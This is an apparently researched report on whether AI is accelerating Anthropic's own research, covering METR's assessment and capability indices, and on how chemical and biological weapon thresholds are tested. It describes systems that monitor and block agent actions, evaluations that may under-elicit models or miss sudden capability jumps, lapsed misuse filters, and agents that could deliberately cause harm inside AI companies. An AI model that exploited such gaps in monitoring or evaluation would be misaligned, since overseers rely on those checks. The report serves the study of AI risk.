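The underlying change may have been more gradual than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests. Suppose the degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve, and AI leads the tasks above a certain point. A shift of 1.7 standard deviations is then enough to raise the share of tasks that AI leads from 1% to 26%, and an equal shift in the next six months would raise it to about 85%. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. But the remaining tasks may be harder to automate than a bell curve implies.

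Another weakness is that a separate copy of Claude rated Claude's work. That copy is likely to share Claude's blind spots, and it may accept exaggerations in the records of what Claude did. If it judged both months in the same way, this bias would distort the change since February less than the 26% itself.

The index also doesn't measure how fast the research is going. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else went on as before, then by Amdahl's law, researchers would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the human time spent on another 64%, they would be 2.4 times as fast. Some tasks also matter much more than others. Choosing a research direction might be one category among hundreds, but a mistake there can waste months of work in all the rest.

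People see little of this work. In August a monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

### The slope of a capability index

A different approach is to ignore how the work gets done and measure how quickly the resulting models improve. Anthropic does this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. The index is based on a method that psychologists developed for exams:

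P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here P is the model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Anthropic fits these numbers to the results of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It can then compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, if the sets overlap enough, and see how many points its best models gain each year.

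Whether progress appears to have sped up depends partly on how the index spaces its points. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130. The pace appears to have doubled, but if each point above 110 represents only half as much real improvement as each point below it, the pace has not changed. The benchmarks can rank the models but can't fully determine the distances between them.

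Benchmark saturation makes capability differences at the top of the scale especially uncertain. Under the formula, going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes almost as large a gain in capability as going from 90% to 95%, so a few faulty questions can greatly change a top model's capability score.

The first clear sign of a change was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic attributed the jump to specific advances by human researchers, who had no meaningful help from the models of the time, according to a passage that andsoitis reposted on a discussion site. The company also promised to watch whether the acceleration continued.

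At first, the faster pace did not seem to last. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the old trend line, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not show how fast the frontier was moving. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one can still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in the pace. Anthropic's internal models make that argument very hard to defend. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

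### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The 1.9 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which is the most thorough outside study of whether AI is speeding up an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR devoted the equivalent of two to three full-time employees to it. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It did not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa writes that it did not ask to.

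To place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. It then compared the growth of AECI scores between March 2024 and October 2025 with the growth since then.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
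| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Read as a probability distribution centred on 1.9, it implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more worrying because it comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these fit the data about equally well. The low end of that range would mean progress hardly accelerated.

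METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence that it could not publish. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

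The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Anthropic could still have reached its threshold, because the doubling need not come entirely from AI.

So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also looked for things that would stop the acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it found no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

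Readers cannot check that last finding. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

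The redactions make the causes of the acceleration harder to judge than its pace. METR saw all the evidence and estimated the pace at about 2, close to the 1.9 from the data it could publish, so the redacted evidence probably doesn't imply a very different speed. But the public has almost no evidence for judging the 80% figure or the absence of bottlenecks, which determine whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz repeats journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

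METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. That division is one of the three measurements the company had proposed to make public in September.

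### From "very low" risk to a plausible crossing

Anthropic's judgement changed during 2026. Its February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

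The survey was the weakest part. METR criticised its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had mostly considered whether AI could fully automate research, although AI could speed research up a great deal before that. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

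By August, Anthropic had changed its description of the risk from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company as saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a true factor above 2 "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

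A factor of 1.97 is below 2, so the public statement was consistent with that indicator. But a reader told only that the factor is below 2 might imagine 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The uncertainty in any of these estimates is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so Anthropic's statement that it had not reached the threshold depended on a difference too small to measure.

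In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had seen far more than in February because it did the review during its eleven weeks at the company.

Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic told investors in its share-listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In the November filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic declares that it has already met the threshold, based on expected progress.

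Cotra argues that Anthropic did not need to appeal to the future. METR found that progress was about twice as fast, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra compares these findings with the two main conditions in the policy and concludes that Anthropic's models have already crossed the threshold. She calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, more important than even the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, so her opinion does not independently confirm METR's findings.

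Anthropic's position is the easiest of these to defend because it rests on what the company expects to happen. It requires only that a pace already close to 2 rise a little further, and METR found nothing likely to prevent that. Cotra's claim is also plausible, but it depends on counting "about 2" as a doubling, and the measurements could easily be 20% too high.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

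METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic made relatively little progress for part of the time before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster. This matters because the policy's threshold is relative to the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained without much help from AI, while METR compared the new pace with an average. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, 1.9 times the average is about 1.6 times the fastest pace.

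The figure of 1.4 for all developers' models raises a related doubt. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the rise since then is a correction and the estimate for Anthropic would be lower. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case including the competitors makes the comparison less reliable and the estimate for Anthropic would stay about where it is.

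Tadepalli attributes more than half of the acceleration to Anthropic's growing research compute. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, but this does not necessarily contradict him. Anthropic could have expanded its experiments much faster than before while its main training runs grew at the usual rate. Hiring could also account for part of the speed-up, as one of the interviewed researchers believed, because a larger staff would have raised Anthropic's pace even if AI had not improved.

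AECI may also not measure the right kind of progress. It relies on tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for developers to use in reinforcement learning. A company that trained its models on more of these tasks could make their scores rise twice as fast without making the models improve twice as fast at everything else. In the shadow evaluations and *Into the Unknown*, models with excellent benchmark scores produced research papers that experts or graders rejected. Kinniment and colleagues, writing two weeks after the assessment, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

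All these doubts could apply at once. Suppose that the true speed-up is a factor of 1.4 and that AI caused half of the increase. AI would then have raised the pace of progress by about 20%, a useful gain but far below the threshold. Greenblatt had expected roughly this gain for 2026.

But METR knew about most of these problems and still chose "about 2" after seeing evidence that its critics have not. It also lists reasons why the true figure could be higher, for example that full automation may be closer than it appears. The surveys, the code figures and the automation index all rose steeply in 2026. Each overstates AI's effect, but it would be odd for all of them to rise this much if AI had sped up research by only a fifth. The case for a small effect is a much better reason to doubt that the pace has exactly doubled than to think that AI has made little difference.

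### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the public knows much less about the other leading companies. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has said that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but Anthropic's figures show that such a share is a poor measure of the pace of research. In the internal figures that Naam collected, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, which suggests that AI's help is often unreliable. But these figures cover single requests, and an agent that often fails can still save a lot of time if people notice the failures quickly.

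Google and OpenAI, along with Anthropic and Meta, have also given METR access to internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR could see the models' written reasoning and non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report. The report assesses whether agents could deliberately cause harm inside an AI company, and does not estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research.

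Outsiders disagree about whether OpenAI gets as much help from AI as Anthropic does. According to a post on Redwood Research's blog, Anthropic is probably getting the larger speed-up, because its best internal models are more useful for engineering. A commenter replied that OpenAI's public models are better at difficult mathematics and algorithms, while Claude is better at working through long routine jobs without stopping. If mathematical and algorithmic work limits progress, OpenAI might gain more.

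The High level in OpenAI's policy corresponds to a labour uplift of about 2. If OpenAI's uplift were 5, half of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, it would be well past that level but still far short of the Critical one. Outsiders can't make even this rough comparison for Google DeepMind, because its policy no longer gives a number for "substantially" faster progress.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a joint statement with the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and signatories from Google and OpenAI. It says that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories warn that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and they want governments and industry to have the option of gaining more time.

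OpenAI's published perplexity figures could help outsiders estimate how fast its models improve in the first stage of training, but not in reinforcement learning. An assessment like METR's at each company, with the same index and baseline, would let outsiders compare the companies and see whether the acceleration at Anthropic is part of a wider change or the result of an unusually good year there.

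## Novel weapons development as a second threshold

Anthropic's scaling policy has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with new ones. Somebody has already done the research for a known weapon, but most people who might want to copy it lack skill, materials or access. An AI can help them by finding and explaining what experts already know. Developing a new weapon takes original research, so the second threshold tests whether an AI can help with novel science in a dangerous field.

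The two thresholds also concern different people. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers models that could help well-funded teams. Anthropic assumes that such teams could already make known weapons, so AI would add little unless they wanted to make new ones. Mowshowitz mostly rejects this distinction, arguing that making a task much easier matters even if some people could already do it.

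Well-funded teams are a real concern. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic adds that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

### Replacing a scarce expert

Under the definition used since 26 May 2026, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team complete the whole project without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023, so Anthropic can't judge a new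 model harmless just because the previous year's model was nearly as helpful.

The revised threshold requires a larger contribution from the AI than the February 2026 wording did, but less damage. Anthropic previously asked whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the damage had to go far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough.

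Anthropic wrote in its update log that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In February the company had admitted that it had no detailed account of which kinds of AI help would matter most, so it makes sense that it later wanted a more specific definition. Focusing on expertise is also reasonable if a lack of expertise is what holds such projects back.

However, the change affected how Anthropic classified its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the company's models may significantly help the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, although that would also have depended on how much damage the resulting weapon could do. Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario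 but worries about ignoring other ways AI could help. He would also like companies to honour a threshold even if they later think crossing it should not count.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it gives people with basic training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process for a known or new threat without human intervention. A model that let a leading specialist do something previously impossible could meet OpenAI's Critical definition without replacing anyone, so it might not meet Anthropic's. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has a single level for such weapons, which covers help for people with low to moderate resources and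 does not separate known weapons from new ones.

### Testing without running the project

Nobody is allowed to build a new weapon to test whether an AI can help. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, which summarises an international review of AI safety, notes that even researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish the results, may accidentally break national security laws or treaties. Companies therefore test AI on proxies, which are harmless or incomplete tasks that seem to need some of the same abilities.

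The simplest proxies are sets of questions that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that such questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They make it easy to compare models, but they require known answers, which a project to develop something new doesn't have.

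Other proxies come closer to research. Some have models analyse biological data or propose creative designs for harmless purposes. In studies of how much models help experts, specialists use a model to plan a difficult project or write a report on a new idea, and other experts judge the result. Companies also ask specialists to explore ideas with a model for a day or two and then say whether the model would have made a real difference to a dangerous project.

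The February results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the findings from these methods can differ. On a test of creative but harmless biological engineering, the model scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. On a set of difficult data-analysis problems, it scored 0.615, compared with a human baseline of 0.573. But when experts used it to write detailed plans, the plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic treats an average of 1.8 or more as evidence that a model lacks the ability. Specialists who talked to the model found it useful for searching the literature and producing many ideas quickly. They also found that it was overconfident, was not consistently original, invented citations, and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

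Anthropic gave more weight to the experts' judgement than to the machine-scored tests, although on those tests alone the model might already seem better than most experts. This is sensible, because choosing between ideas is a large part of original research, and weakness at it also spoiled the AI-written papers in the shadow evaluations. But the decision now depends mostly on the least repeatable evidence.

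### What the proxies can miss

The panels are small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 System Card*, an outside review of the public evidence on a later model, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main evaluations, and only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons. If a model would give decisive help to one specialist in ten, perhaps because that person lacks only what the model can supply, a panel of three would include no such specialist 73% of the time, and a panel of ten would include none 35% of the time.

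Experts also disagree about which results are alarming. In one of the February trials, some reports worried some of the experts, but none worried all of them. If a company counts a result as alarming only when the experts agree, it will tend to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

A model may also score low because the testers did not bring out its full ability. On one design task, the human baseline participants had two to three hours, while Claude Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. At the prices and wages quoted in the outside review, the tokens cost $50 and the human time $300 to $750. The review itself estimates that people got two to ten times the model's resources. It recommends giving the model more resources and reporting how its score changes.

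The tested model may also be weaker than one an attacker could build from it. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from Opus 4.6's training data, which lowered the model's scores. The company acknowledged that a sophisticated thief might undo this with further training.

Proxies can also exaggerate the danger. A convincing written plan may fail in the laboratory, and a test on a computer doesn't measure the practical skill that beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial struggled to acquire. However, that trial provides little evidence about CB-2, because the hypothetical team already has trained scientists.

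*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* objects to relying on a single, final threshold, because any missing ability is then an argument that the model has not crossed it. The post proposes earlier levels, with triggers that companies commit to before they see evaluation results. Partial evidence would then count towards more caution, and a company would have to justify not acting on it. These levels would still need human judgement, but they would make inconvenient results harder to explain away.

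### The 2026 judgements

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It based this rating on Opus 4.6's limited abilities, because the company's strongest safeguards targeted known weapons and did not cover everything that might help with new ones. Blocking every use that might help with new weapons could hold back a lot of beneficial biology. Anthropic did not know whether it could make the risk very low with trade-offs that society should accept.

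The August report, which covered models up to 15 July, kept the risk rating at "low", with what the company calls substantial uncertainty, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating stayed the same even though Anthropic by then had far more capable models and a different threshold.

The August report also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from a new weapon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that any given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times as high at both ends, as one would expect with about ten such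 actors.

"Low" describes the probability, roughly 0.2% a year at the top of that range, much better than it describes the stakes. Anthropic thinks the damage could be at least ten times that of COVID-19, and it notes that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2% yearly chance of something ten times as bad would mean twice that expected damage.

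Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, given how often dangerous material has escaped in the past. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, which is the quantity in question. If a model made success three times as likely for every actor, the estimate would triple. Even so, he thinks the rating of "low" was reasonable for the time being.

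In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. The outside review agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but found it highly concerning that Anthropic had reported no independent check of this judgement, even though the company had given outsiders early access to test other risks. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. That model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

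In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's expert study. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours, and 27 of the 32 participants in the two scenarios said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If 16 hours counts as two working days, and the estimate assumes the same number of people, the model made the work about 7.5 times faster.

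But the work was not good enough to be very dangerous. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered. It could make a team much faster without giving it the judgement of a leading specialist, which is what the threshold depends on.

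### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision because he thinks a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model past the threshold. He is less confident in the method. Each new model scores a little higher and Anthropic decides that the score is not yet high enough to matter, but the company has not made clear what score would be. He expects that one day someone will find a way around the models' usual failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

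A simple calculation shows why a smooth rise in scores could hide a jump. Suppose that a project has ten parts, that all of them have to work, and that a model gets each one right with the same independent probability:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A test that averages the scores for the parts would show steady progress from 50% to 95%, while the chance of completing the project rose 600-fold. The jump could be even sharper if a single weakness, such as poor judgement of ideas, spoils most attempts. A better model might remove that weakness, but so might a human expert who supplies the judgement, or software that makes the model check its ideas more carefully. Software made a large difference of this kind in the Station study.

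More frequent tests would help only if they measured the relevant weakness. The outside review criticized Anthropic for apparently introducing no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May, and warned that studies with human experts may become too slow as models improve faster. A company may also use a model internally for weeks before such a study is finished.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, even though it judged all three models to be below CB-2. This partly protects against discovering too late that a model has crossed the threshold, because the safeguards already apply to ordinary users. But safeguards can fail unnoticed. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological misuse did not run on about 133 million exchanges by outside contractors. Anthropic found no clearly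 concerning misuse, but said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere.

### One expert or a whole research organisation

Replacing one rare expert is a lower bar than replacing all of a company's research scientists and engineers, which is one way to meet Anthropic's research-automation threshold. For CB-2, the model has to supply only the expertise that a team cannot hire. The team can still do the laboratory work, manage the project and correct some of the model's mistakes, so the model doesn't have to work alone for years or cope with every obstacle in a project the size of the Manhattan Project.

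CB-2 covers a narrow range of expertise but requires a high level of it. A company's research staff includes many people who do fairly routine work, and agents took over much of that work first. The specialists in CB-2 are among the best few hundred in the world, and they are needed mainly for their judgement, the area where the models of 2026 were weakest.

In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had crossed neither threshold. Mowshowitz agrees about CB-2 but objects to the decision on research automation, citing METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. These views are compatible because doubling the pace of AI progress also meets the research threshold, and a model can contribute to that without replacing anyone. CB-2 has had no similar criterion for speed since May, so a model that made a weapons team many times as fast would not meet it as long as the team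 still needed its specialist.

The research threshold includes weapons development among the fields it covers, but Anthropic's formal tests for the threshold cover only AI research. For the August report, the company also asked about progress in other fields and mostly found it too early to see a large effect. People in biotechnology said that physical bottlenecks had kept language models from shortening development much. Some of those bottlenecks would also slow a weapons programme, but a secret programme would not wait for clinical trials or a regulator's approval.
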